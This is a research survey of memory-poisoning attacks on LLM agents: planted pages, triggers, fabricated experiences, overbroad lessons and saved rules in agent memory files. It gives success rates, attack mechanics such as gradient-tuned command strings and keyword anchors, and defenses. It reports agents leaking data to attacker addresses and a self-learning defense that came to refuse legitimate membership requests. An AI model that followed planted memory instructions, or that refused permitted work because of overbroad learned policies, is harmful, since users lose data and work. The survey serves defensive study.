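The cosine compares the page with a summary of the segment. A language model extracts keywords, and the keyword overlap is the number that the page and segment share divided by the number of distinct keywords across the two. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. *Memory OS of AI Agent* (2025), which originally described the system, adds the two scores without weighting them. With λ = 0.5, the weighted version gives half that sum, so halving the threshold selects the same pages.

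In a hypothetical example, λ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and a health segment has the keywords *health*, *symptoms*, *treatment* and *diet*. A page has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the segment. If the page's keywords are *health*, *symptoms* and *treatment*, the overlap is 3/4 and the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the software files the page in that segment. If the page shares no keywords with the segment, the score is 0.30 and the software doesn't file it there. An attacker who controls the keywords can therefore get a page filed under a topic it only loosely resembles.

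The first part of the planted text, the anchor, exploits this rule. It names the topic, tells the keyword model which keywords to return and lists many common questions on the topic. The list moves the page's embedding toward the center of the topic, so the embedding is fairly close to most questions instead of very close to one. The attacker can write the anchor without knowing anything about the embedding model.

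The second part is the command, a short string of tokens that looks mostly like nonsense but makes the model give a reply chosen by the attacker. Earlier methods tuned such strings for one prompt and one position. In a memory system, the string may appear early or late, among records the attacker has never seen, in a prompt of any length. Tian and colleagues therefore built imitation prompts of 372 to 1,958 words and inserted the string at different depths. At each step, their method uses the model's gradients to propose new tokens, then keeps the version that makes the chosen reply most likely on average across a sample of prompts and positions.

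### What InjecMEM's success rates measure

Tian and colleagues filled the memory with conversations on 19 topics, planted one page, and then asked about 50 questions on the target topic while adding conversations on other topics. Averaged over the 19 topics, the software retrieved the planted page for 61.4% of first questions, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first 50. The last figure is an average, although the paper's summary gives it as "up to 35.4%". The rate over 50 questions ranged from 27.8% for news to 47.2% for agriculture. The average was 8.8% when a plain paragraph about the topic replaced the anchor.

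The 76.6% attack success rate is conditional on retrieval. It counts only questions for which the planted page had reached the prompt, and gives the share of those for which the agent gave the chosen reply. The paper's comparison of two memory systems supplies retrieval rates that belong with it:

| Memory system | Planted page retrieved (%) | Chosen reply when retrieved (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
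| MemoryOS | 46.5 | 76.6 | 35.6 |
| MemGPT | 37.2 | 48.6 | 18.1 |

In each row, the last figure is the product of the other two. The 46.5% equals the mean of the rates for the first question, the first ten and the first 50, so it gives extra weight to questions asked soon after the planting. Over a longer period, the combined rate would presumably fall below 35.6%.

The chosen reply was an insulting refusal to answer. A fixed reply makes success easy to check, but producing one is much simpler than making a series of tool calls toward the attacker's goal. The experiments did not test whether a planted command could make an agent do the latter.

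### White-box access and transfer between models

To tune the command, the attacker needs the weights of the model that runs the agent. The tests used small open-weight models from 2024, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, so these results are also dated, even though the paper is more recent.

The commands transferred poorly between models. One tuned on Qwen2.5-7B produced the chosen reply in 78.4% of retrievals on that model and 75.6% on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the 3B and 14B versions. Tuning on the 1.5B and 7B versions together raised the rates to 36.8% on the 3B model and 64.2% on the 14B model. A command tuned jointly on Qwen and Mistral never worked on Llama, but joining three separately tuned commands into one string worked on all three families, at rates of 66 to 78%. An attacker can therefore cover several likely models, but needs the weights of each one or of a close relative.

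Planted text can work on newer models without gradient tuning. In the MemoryDojo experiments, a language model revised the text after seeing the results of trial runs, with no access to the target's gradients. The text Yang and colleagues tuned for GPT-5.6-Luna also had strong effects on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6-Luna followed even untuned text in 14 to 24% of the later tasks for which the memory system recalled it, whereas plainly worded commands never worked in Tian and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and goals, but weak transfer between models looks like a limit of gradient-tuned strings more than of planted text in general.

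### Memories that rewrite the text

AgentPoison and InjecMEM rely on exact wording, and MINJA relies on a whole chain of reasoning. Many memory systems store facts extracted from a conversation rather than the original text. Wang and colleagues tested AgentPoison and MINJA on three such systems and on one that stores text unchanged, each holding 2,000 ordinary records. They adapted AgentPoison so that the attacker had to plant the text through conversation. The table shows the share of test questions for which the final answer followed the planted text, given as a range across three agents (personal, medical and financial).

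| Memory | AgentPoison (%) | MINJA (%) | *MemPoison* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept unchanged | 43–72 | 6–45 | 92–99 |
| A-Mem | 6–31 | 11–26 | 89–90 |
| LangMem | 0–2 | 1–3 | 77–83 |
| Mem0 | 0–2 | 3–14 | 91–95 |

The extraction step damaged AgentPoison by dropping the trigger as irrelevant, storing the trigger and the harmful content as separate facts, or rewording the trigger so that later requests no longer matched it. With MINJA, it often lost part of the reasoning.

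The researchers designed their own attack around these failures. It joins the trigger and the harmful content in one statement, so that neither makes sense alone. It also tunes the trigger to resemble the name of a person, place or organization, because models tend to copy names exactly. One interaction was enough to plant the record. On Mem0 with the personal agent, the attack succeeded for 85% of questions containing the trigger with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6. Rewriting therefore stops attacks not designed for it, but an attacker who plans for it can still succeed, even against 2026 models. As with AgentPoison, the attacker must still get the trigger into the later request. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the user will ask the agent to read.

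### Memory drift

Whether a planted record is retrieved also depends on the other records in the store. Memory drift, the change in a store as new records arrive, can push a planted record out of the results or surround it with different text. Tian and colleagues attribute the fall in retrieval from 61.4% to 35.4% to the growing number of exchanges on the target topic. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defense with formal guarantees, also quantifies how much legitimate records dilute an attack.

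Yang and colleagues tested how records added before or after the planted one change its effect. In mixed series of up to 60 tasks, the planted text changed fewer tasks over time in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed around 15%, apparently because Letta includes a block of core memory in every prompt. But when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, Letta recalled the planted text in 7.94% of later tasks, down from 55.66%, and the agent never followed it. The existing memories may have kept the new text out of the core block.

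In that fuller memory, the planted text changed between 0 and 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. For A-MEM and Memora, the attack succeeded less often almost entirely because the planted text was recalled less often. Its recall rate fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the rate at which agents followed it once recalled stayed a little above 10%.

A trigger protects a planted record from drift much better than a topic does. Wang and colleagues' record still came first for more than 95% of triggered questions when they increased the number of ordinary records from 1,000 to 7,000, because the trigger placed it in a region of its own. An attacker who cannot influence later requests has to rely on a topic, and the planted record then becomes less likely to be retrieved as the agent stores more records about that topic.

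Filters on retrieved records reduce the risk further, but they can also block harmless records. Tian and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors, which lowered retrieval of the planted page from 46.5% to between 35.2% and 39.1%. A filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable removed every planted page, but it also blocked 71.8% of harmless ones. The filter in *MIND* (2026) did better on the question set that AgentPoison used. Averaged over four models, it cut attack success from 46.7% to 19.6% at the retrieval step and from 72.8% to 33.9% at the action step.

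### The access a defended network would have

An offensive agent, one used to break into computer systems, normally keeps its memory on machines its operator controls. AgentPoison requires editing that memory, so a defender using it would have to break into those machines, which is known as hack-back. The defender could avoid this if the agent also retrieves from a public source that the defender can contribute to, such as a collection of published attack techniques.

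MINJA also assumes access that a network defender does not have. The defender is not one of the agent's users, so they cannot ask the agent questions or read its answers. They could send the agent several replies during one intrusion, but they would not see whether it had reproduced the bridging steps, so they would not know when to shorten the text. They also have no obvious victim term to use, because they do not know the names of the agent's later targets.

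InjecMEM comes closest, because its one interaction doesn't have to be a message from a user. Tian and colleagues illustrate a version in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the planted text, but they give no success rate for it. A defended network already supplies much of what an intruder's tools return, including web pages, files and error messages. Its defenders usually lack knowledge of the intruder's model, however. They could prepare commands for several popular open-weight models, but not for a model whose weights are private.

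The MemoryDojo experiments match the defender's position better than any of the three attacks, because the attacker controls only one tool result. However, the agents did everyday tasks, and the people running them were not on guard against hostile text. The low rates in a well-filled memory are probably the better guide to an offensive agent that has already completed many engagements (operations against separate targets).

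The defender has one advantage in that an offensive agent's engagements have much in common. The agent will probably scan for services, try credentials and search files at the next target too. In the mixed series, planted text changed tasks in its own domain more often than tasks in other domains, so text tied to one of those steps would be more likely to be recalled there than text about the defender's own systems.

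## MemoryGraft and OEP: poisoned lessons from past tasks

MINJA worked because the agent copied its own earlier reasoning. Agents with experience memory do this by design: they store what worked in one task and reuse it in similar ones. An attacker who influences which lessons enter the memory can change how the agent works without giving it an instruction. In 2025 researchers did this with records of made-up successes. Several attacks from 2026 instead use lessons that are true in the tasks where the agent learned them.

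### How agents reuse experience

Memory designs differ in what they keep from past tasks. ExpeL, a 2024 design, compares an agent's successes and failures and writes general lessons in plain language. It then gives the agent those lessons along with similar past cases, according to *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). ReasoningBank stores abstract pieces of reasoning. Other designs store step-by-step procedures that the agent can carry out directly.

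*STRATA* (2026) finds that concrete procedures transfer more strongly to new tasks than abstract reasoning does, but cause more damage when they don't fit. In one example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, the agent had to find a living thing. Hermes's memory design retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems generally give agents the selected experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

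Remembered outcomes also affect whether an agent refuses a malicious task. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) had one agent send malicious tasks to another and varied what the receiving agent remembered. That agent was less likely to refuse if it remembered a success and more likely to refuse if it remembered a failure. Memory had a larger effect than any warning label on the message, although strong labels cut the share of tasks that got past refusal by 56 to 61 percentage points.

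### MemoryGraft: successes that never happened

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits this tendency to imitate success in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking document, such as a project's README file, that contains a block of code. While reading the document, the agent runs the code, which builds a store of past "experiences" and saves it where later sessions will load it.

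The store held 110 records, each pairing a request with a solution that had supposedly worked. A hundred described sound practice, and the other ten described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step and recording it as passed. Those ten were labeled as validated and safe.

For each new request, the software ran one search by shared words and another by embedding similarity, then combined the top three records from each. A planted record therefore had to rank in the top three of only one search to be retrieved. Across 12 ordinary data-analysis requests, 23 of the 48 retrieved records (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9.1% of the store.

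This figure measures only the recall step. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did so. The test also favored the attacker, whose document supplied both the harmless and the harmful records, so the planted records did not compete with a large store of genuine experience. The attack also requires an agent that runs code from a stranger's document, and an attacker who can get code run that way would usually have more direct ways to do harm.

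In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *MemPoison*, later adapted MemoryGraft to a GPT-4o agent solving math problems. The attack caused errors in the agent's answers to 52.6% of the test questions.

As a defense, Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign each record after completing and validating the task, and ignore unsigned records. This should stop the agent from using experiences imported from a document. But if the agent draws a bad lesson from tasks it really did, it will presumably sign that lesson too.

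### OEP: a true lesson in the wrong place

OEP, short for Obsessive Experience Poisoning, gets the agent to write the bad lesson itself. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that reflects on recent conversations and stores general rules for later sessions. They submit ten cases, each with an unusual task, a way of handling it, and a severe but plausible consequence of choosing wrongly. The attacker wants the agent to learn a method that is correct for these unusual tasks but unreliable for most others.

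In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent books a beach trip without checking the forecast, and a hurricane strands the traveler. It then books a ski cabin the same way, and a blizzard traps the guest. The agent reflects on these cases and stores a rule to check the weather before any travel booking. Later, a user asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting they must attend. The agent checks the weather first, which adds a step but doesn't change the booking.

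Suppose 20 of every 100 bookings are for outdoor trips, where the check is useful. If the stored rule mentions outdoor trips, the agent makes 20 checks. If the rule has lost that condition, it makes 100 checks and wastes 80. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the general form. Let c₀ be the setting in which the agent learned an action, and suppose the action is right there and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows its notes exactly will then do harm at these rates:

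- if the note keeps the setting: 0
- if the note drops the setting: P(x ≠ c₀), the chance that a new task x comes from a different setting

In the travel example, the second rate is 0.8 if a wasted check counts as the harm. Testing the rule on the original beach trip would not reveal the problem, because both versions of the note lead to the same correct action there. The test has to include tasks outside the original setting.

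GPT-4o stored the intended kind of rule in 68 to 85% of trials, depending on the subject. At the final step, the attack caused new errors on 59.1% of math questions and 52.0% of medical questions, and added steps to 71.9% of tool-use requests. GPT-5.4, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, was no safer on math, where its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6%. Its accuracy on medical questions fell less, from 93.1% to 69.4%. It still completed 96.5% of tool-use requests, but took an average of 3.08 steps instead of 1.31.

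The attack relies on invented, frightening consequences as well as correct solutions. When Wang and colleagues removed the consequences and left only the tasks and solutions, the attack changed 10 to 18% of results on GPT-4o, compared with 52 to 72% for the full version. The prompt for the reflection step probably helped too. The model had to act as a safety analyst and state the single most important principle, but did not have to say when it applies. The attack was weak when ordinary cases made up most of the batch under reflection, and strongest when the attacker had supplied every case.

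### A defense that learns too much from a real attack

In November 2026, Noor and Jiang's *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* described an attack that needed no invented consequences. Its target was SED, a security system that learns from past attacks, introduced by Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Evolving Defense*. After each task, a model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model turns the incident into a policy describing what to look for and how to respond. SED adds the most relevant policies to the agent's system prompt on later tasks. In Le and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks containing prompt injections, SED cut the injections' success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%.

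Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content that an agent would read while working in a simulated Slack workspace. The instruction was to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, running on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, did so, and the judge correctly labeled the incident harmful. SED should have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it learned to treat membership changes in general as suspicious. The attacker never wrote to SED's memory or supplied the wording of the policy.

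The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to invite people or add them to channels. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. In the comparison condition, SED had learned from one ordinary injection but not from the membership attack.

| Outcome | Comparison memory | After the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership requests completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
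| Runs with at least one such request refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts after the membership attack, so a security test would have shown no problem. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests. A single incident produced the full effect. As harmless tasks accumulated, the completion rate recovered to roughly 60 to 65%, but the policy stayed in memory.

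The attack has to succeed once before SED can learn from it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b followed the injection, but the effect was weaker and more variable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections tested, so there was no harmful incident to learn from. The judge also sometimes labeled legitimate work, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. SED could then learn an overly strict policy without an attacker.

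This route suits a defended network better than OEP does, because the defender only has to control what really happens when the intruder's agent tries something, and doesn't have to be a user of that agent. If a common technique fails on a decoy (a fake system built to attract intruders), the agent may store the failure without recording where it happened, and then avoid the technique at its next target. Noor and Jiang's result suggests that such a lesson would make the agent less capable, but it doesn't show that a defender could steer the agent toward a chosen action.

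### Is a poisoned lesson harder to filter?

A filter that looks for commands, false statements or unsafe procedures may find none of these in a lesson that is true in its original setting. Wang and colleagues tested this with five attacks on the same GPT-4o agent, first with no defense, then with a filter on user prompts, and then with a language model that audited both prompts and memories. The table gives the share of math questions on which each attack caused an error.

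| Attack | No defense (%) | Prompt filter (%) | Auditing model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 97.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| MINJA | 68.9 | 65.4 | 14.9 |
| MemoryGraft | 52.6 | 50.6 | 5.4 |
| AgentPoison | 46.3 | 48.9 | 5.7 |
| OEP | 59.1 | 58.6 | 40.3 |

The auditing model stopped most of MemoryGraft but missed most of OEP, even though its instructions were to look for rules drawn from unusual cases and presented as general principles. Noor and Jiang found a similar contrast. False reports of harm placed in tool results did not fool SED's judge in any of ten cases, but a real incident got through because the judge assessed it correctly.

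Zhang and colleagues went further by using only tasks the agent had completed correctly. Their attacker chooses which 15 successes the agent learns from and attaches notes crediting one behavior for each success. In one test, the agent had to decide whether one sentence implies a second, and it learned to say yes whenever the second appeared word for word inside the first. This rule works for "the nurse laughed and the driver sneezed", which does imply that the driver sneezed, but fails for "the nurse beside the driver sneezed", where it was the nurse who sneezed. When the agent used AutoSkill, a system that turns experience into skills, the resulting skill turned 73.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's previously correct answers on this test into the intended errors. Across three kinds of task and two such systems, the rate for GPT-5.5 was 17 to 52%.

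By contrast, the learning process often rejected records that showed the harmful behavior openly. In 36 attempts with two earlier attacks of that kind, it rejected 24, kept part of the behavior in 9 and learned all of it in 3.

These results support the argument, but both attacks also depended on text that a filter could examine. OEP lost most of its effect without the invented disasters. When Zhang and colleagues removed their explanatory notes from the sentence test, accuracy rose from 24% to 96%, slightly above its level without an attack. A filter could flag unverified claims about consequences or causes, even when the solution beside them is correct. Stronger auditors may also help. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, found that small classifiers missed a planted instruction written as a compliance rule, while judges built on frontier models flagged it. Leong did not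 test true lessons, and the OEP comparison used an agent running on a 2024 model, so neither shows how well a current auditor would do.

SED's mistake is harder for a content filter to catch, because the incident was real and the judge described it correctly. Agents also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that came to associate changing a substance's state with heat sources, although many such tasks require cooling. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes another that took a routine for writing files in the programming language R and applied it to C++. An operator who finds an overbroad lesson may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone planted it.

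### Limiting a lesson to its setting

The obvious fix is to store each lesson with the conditions under which it holds. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety filter by pairing each description of a request to block with a similar request to allow. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the filter refused 7 to 14% of harmless requests, compared with 28 to 85% for earlier filters.

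Noor and Jiang applied the same idea to SED. Giving the policy-writing model one matching legitimate request raised completion of legitimate requests on Nemotron from 52% to 82%. They also built an automatic check that generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, tests whether a proposed policy would block them, and has the model narrow the policy if so. This check raised completion on Nemotron to 88%. On gpt-oss-120b, completion rose from 44% to 72% with the matching request and to 60% with the automatic check. SED still blocked the injection in every case.

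A field stating when a lesson applies is not enough by itself. SED's policies had one, and the model still wrote the policies too broadly. Keeping the original cases instead of a summary preserves more of the setting, but in Wang and colleagues' tests this only reduced OEP's effect on math questions from 59.1% to 47.1%. Having several agents debate a rule before storing it reduced the effect to 28.9%.

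The agent can also misapply a well-written rule. Noor and Jiang saw refusals even when the stored policy contained the right exception. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a retrieved experience fits the current task and leaving it out if it doesn't. *STRATA* links procedures with opposite goals, so retrieving one also brings up a warning. This raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7, though success still depends on the model following the warning. *After the Fix* (2026) leaves open whether written conditions help an agent reuse its lessons or only make it more cautious.

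The operator of an offensive agent could use the same protections, but restricting a lesson to one network would keep it from helping the agent at the next target as well as from misleading it. For lessons to help at later targets, the operator would have to tie them to conditions that recur, such as a particular version of a server program. A decoy can imitate that version, and a false lesson learned from the decoy would then apply to every real server that runs it.

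## Agents that keep notes in files: when a saved instruction is obeyed

OpenClaw loads its memory files at the start of every session, so a planted entry in them has already passed the recall step.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much authority a note gains just by being in memory. They gave an OpenClaw agent 30 office tasks. Without a planted note, the agent never added a section on risks and assumptions to its documents. When a planted note presented such a section as the convention, the agent added one in 14 of the 30 tasks. A contrary instruction from the user reduced the count to 0, and a contrary policy elsewhere in memory reduced it to 4. The model could disregard the note, but only if someone had already written a contrary instruction or policy. OpenClaw's files hold the user's preferences, the agent's own summaries and claims from outside sources, and nothing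 in them marks which text has more authority.

### The same rule in two harnesses

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured the write and act steps in OpenClaw and Claude Code. They ran both harnesses on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results may not hold for Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. The attacker hid a rule in a quiz question that the user asked the agent to answer. Each of the four rules applied to one kind of office work. One told the agent to invite an outsider to every new calendar event, and the others would make it leak information through emails, shared documents and forms. In a new session, the user then asked for an ordinary task of the matching kind. Combining 30 questions, four rules and three file formats gave 360 samples.

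| Harness | Model | Rule stored (%) | Leak in the same session (%) | Leak in a later session (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4 | 52.2 | 82.5 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3-Max | 61.7 | 6.4 | 70.0 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6 | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3-Max | 68.1 | 43.3 | 30.8 |

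The last column covers agents that already had the rule in memory. Multiplying it by the write rate gives a rough estimate of how often an agent both saves the rule and later obeys it, from about 64% for Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 21% for OpenClaw with Qwen3-Max.

In Claude Code, Qwen3-Max rarely leaked anything in the session where it read the rule. Among runs that stored the rule, at most about 10% leaked in that session, yet the model leaked in 70% of later sessions. A model can therefore ignore a hostile rule on first reading but still save it and follow it later. In OpenClaw, the same model leaked less often in later sessions than in the first, so the harness matters as well as the model.

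The file format mainly affected the write step. Claude Code stored the rule from 91.4% of plain-text sources, 61.9% of PDFs and 47.5% of images. OpenClaw's rates were 99.4%, 67.2% and 54.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, while the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. Wording also mattered, at least in Claude Code, which stored 83.0% of rules written as if the user were asking but only 48.1% of those written impersonally.

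Doing ordinary work first did not reliably make the agent less likely to follow a saved rule. After five harmless sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code followed the calendar rule in 93.3% of trials, down from 96.7%, and the form rule in 50.0%, down from 86.7%.

### Resistance at the write step only

Pulipaka and colleagues tested more models and measured recall separately. Their write test paired 700 documents with false memories, using 15 kinds of source such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or persona, and in the other 200 it was meant to steer an agent's actions. To test recall, they placed 400 of these memories in a store alongside harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. The table shows the results for the action-steering memories when the later task was on a related subject.

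| Model | Stored (%) | Recalled (%) | Followed when recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the other models at the write step, often openly refusing to save the planted text. But once a planted entry was in its memory, it followed the entry in 60% of related tasks. An entry that arrives by another route, such as a shared project file, would bypass most of that protection.

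These write rates are for models that control their own memory tool. When a separate program decided what to save after each conversation, the rate for GPT-5.5 fell to 46.5%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer entries when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. In the setup with the separate program, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3 to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. These percentages account for failures at every step of the attack.

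### Why a stored rule may have no effect

Leong designed an experiment in which the write and recall steps almost always succeed, so the results depend mainly on the act step. In the first of four sessions, the user asked an agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save them. The collection contained a fake memo requiring all outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to draft a project status email. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent an email that leaked information, normally to the attacker's address.

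The main test used nine open-weight models, with 40 runs of each model in each of seven conditions. One condition had no defense, and the others had one each. The agent saved the rule in all 2,520 attack runs, and recalled it in all 2,160 runs of the six conditions that left the recall tool in place. These rates don't show how often an agent would save or recall a planted rule in ordinary use, because the user had asked the agent to save such rules and the collection held only three documents, two of them planted.

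Without a defense, eight of the nine models followed the rule in 39 or 40 of their 40 runs. The ninth, QwQ-32B, never did. It put the outside address in its draft, reasoned about the conflict and declined to send the draft. But it had followed the rule in all ten runs of an earlier test with a larger context limit, so it does not refuse consistently.

In October 2026, Leong ran the attack on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Three of them stored the attacker's address in most runs but never leaked anything. In a follow-up, the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send the email as well as draft it. The table shows selected results as numbers of runs.

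| Model | Attacker's address stored | Leaked when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 40 | 8 of 40 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
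| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 looked safe in the draft test because it sent no email. When the task called for sending one, it added the attacker's address every time. A low action rate may therefore just mean that the later task gave the model no occasion to act. Weak results on unrelated tasks in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment suggest that low relevance also reduces the action rate.

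The wording of the saved note explains much of the remaining difference. GPT-5.6-sol often saved the rule with a note that someone should verify it first. In the follow-up, it leaked in all 5 runs where it had stored a plain instruction, but in none of the 7 where the note asked for verification or the 8 where it had not stored the address. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked in 6 of the 12 runs where it had stored a plain instruction. It sent no email in 3 of its 20 runs, so in at least 3 of the other 6 plain-instruction runs it must have emailed only the right people despite having the instruction in memory. For Claude Opus 4.8, all four stored records were warnings about the attack. So most of the models that seem to recall an instruction and decline it had already weakened or rejected it when they wrote the note. Leong's samples are small, and the evidence is correlational because the models chose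 the wording themselves.

These measurements are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of Leong's study, an error in the memory tool discarded the rule and kept only a label. GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 10 runs with that error and in 10 of 10 without it.

A model's low rate of saving planted text in one attack is weak evidence about how it will handle another, because the attack's setting can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the attacker's address in only one of Leong's ten runs, and it saved that address as a warning. In Ma and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw, the same model stored the attacker's claims 63 to 100% of the time, and the attack achieved its goal in 53 to 100% of later sessions. Their planted text looked like a routine update in an email, chat, forum or marketplace listing that the agent was supposed to read.

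### Stopping the write

A filter can work only if it checks the planted text. Two of Leong's six defenses had no effect because they screened the user's request, and the attack was in a memo the agent retrieved. Two others screened retrieved documents, but the small models they used never flagged the memo in 360 runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials, with no false alarms on harmless compliance documents. However, the memo was the only attack Leong tested these three models on, and they were not run as part of the agent.

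Instructions to the model can also reduce memory writes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three defenses against false memories about preferences and beliefs: a plain warning against saving memories from outside content, an automatically optimized version of that warning, and markers around untrusted text with a strict reminder. They then let the attacker adapt to each defense. In each cell below, the first figure is the write rate for the original attack and the second is the rate for the adapted one.

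| Defense | GPT-5.5 (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Plain warning | 94.6 / 90.4 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 89.4 / 96.6 |
| Optimized warning | 1.2 / 15.2 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 |
| Markers and reminder | 4.6 / 4.8 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 |

The optimized warning seemed very effective until the attacker adapted to it. Markers held up better on GPT-5.5 and Kimi but did little on DeepSeek, so an operator would have to retest a defense after changing models.

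Another defense is to have the user confirm an entry before the agent saves it to memory. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes doing this selectively, by sorting candidate entries into those to accept, review or quarantine. Ordinary preferences are accepted without review, while security-sensitive operations wait for it. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler substitute on the calendar rule. Before and after the user's request, they placed a reminder to get explicit confirmation before saving outside instructions or taking any rule-based action that might disclose information.

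The reminder cut the write rate for PDFs from 83.3% to 6.7% in Claude Code and from 53.3% to 0% in OpenClaw, with similar results for images. Instructions in plain text were still written to memory in 84.4% of trials in Claude Code and 66.7% in OpenClaw. When the rule was already in memory, the reminder made almost no difference. Cross-session success stayed at 96.7% in Claude Code and went from 97.8% to 96.7% in OpenClaw. The agents may not have applied the part about outside content to a rule in their own notes, and they may not have treated inviting one more person to a meeting as disclosure. These figures come only from the calendar task, where the attack was strongest.

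An operator who adds such a reminder after an attack therefore still has to clean the memory. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), which demonstrates a planted rule in OpenClaw's main memory file, proposes restoring a checkpoint saved before the attack. Deleting a single entry is riskier because four of Leong's nine models saved content from the planted documents under more than one name in nearly every undefended run. Removing the forwarding rule could therefore leave the attacker's address in memory.

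### Limiting what recalled text can do

Defenses at the recall step use an entry's provenance (where it came from) or a trust score based on it. A label that the model only reads may not help. When Leong marked each recalled memory as unvalidated, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still leaked in all 50 runs.

Software can enforce the limit instead. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that caps how far a low-trust source can change a stored belief. In a small coding test, a false claim from the web that a project had moved to another database misled an ordinary memory in every trial and the capped one in none. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, it misled the capped memory in every trial. Tracing the claim to its origin brought the rate back to 0%. The cap also made the system reject a true correction from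 a low-trust source.

The record of where a note came from can be lost when a model summarizes several entries into one. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) address this by signing each entry and recording which earlier entries influenced it, so that distrust of an entry carries over to any note derived from it. In a deterministic test setup, their system reduced the success rate of three attacks to zero and added less than a millisecond of delay per operation. Because that test isolates the mechanism, it doesn't show how accurately the system would trace influence through a working model.

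A blunter defense is to remove the agent's recall tool. This was the only one of Leong's six defenses that worked consistently, and it reduced leaks to 0% on all seven models whose undefended results were reproducible. It can fail if the source of the planted text is still available. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Mistral Large 3 searched the document collection again, found the original memo and leaked in 39 of 40 runs. A milder version kept the tool but removed unfamiliar addresses and forwarding rules from what it returned. That stopped the attack on all three models Leong reports results for, but an attacker could disguise the address.

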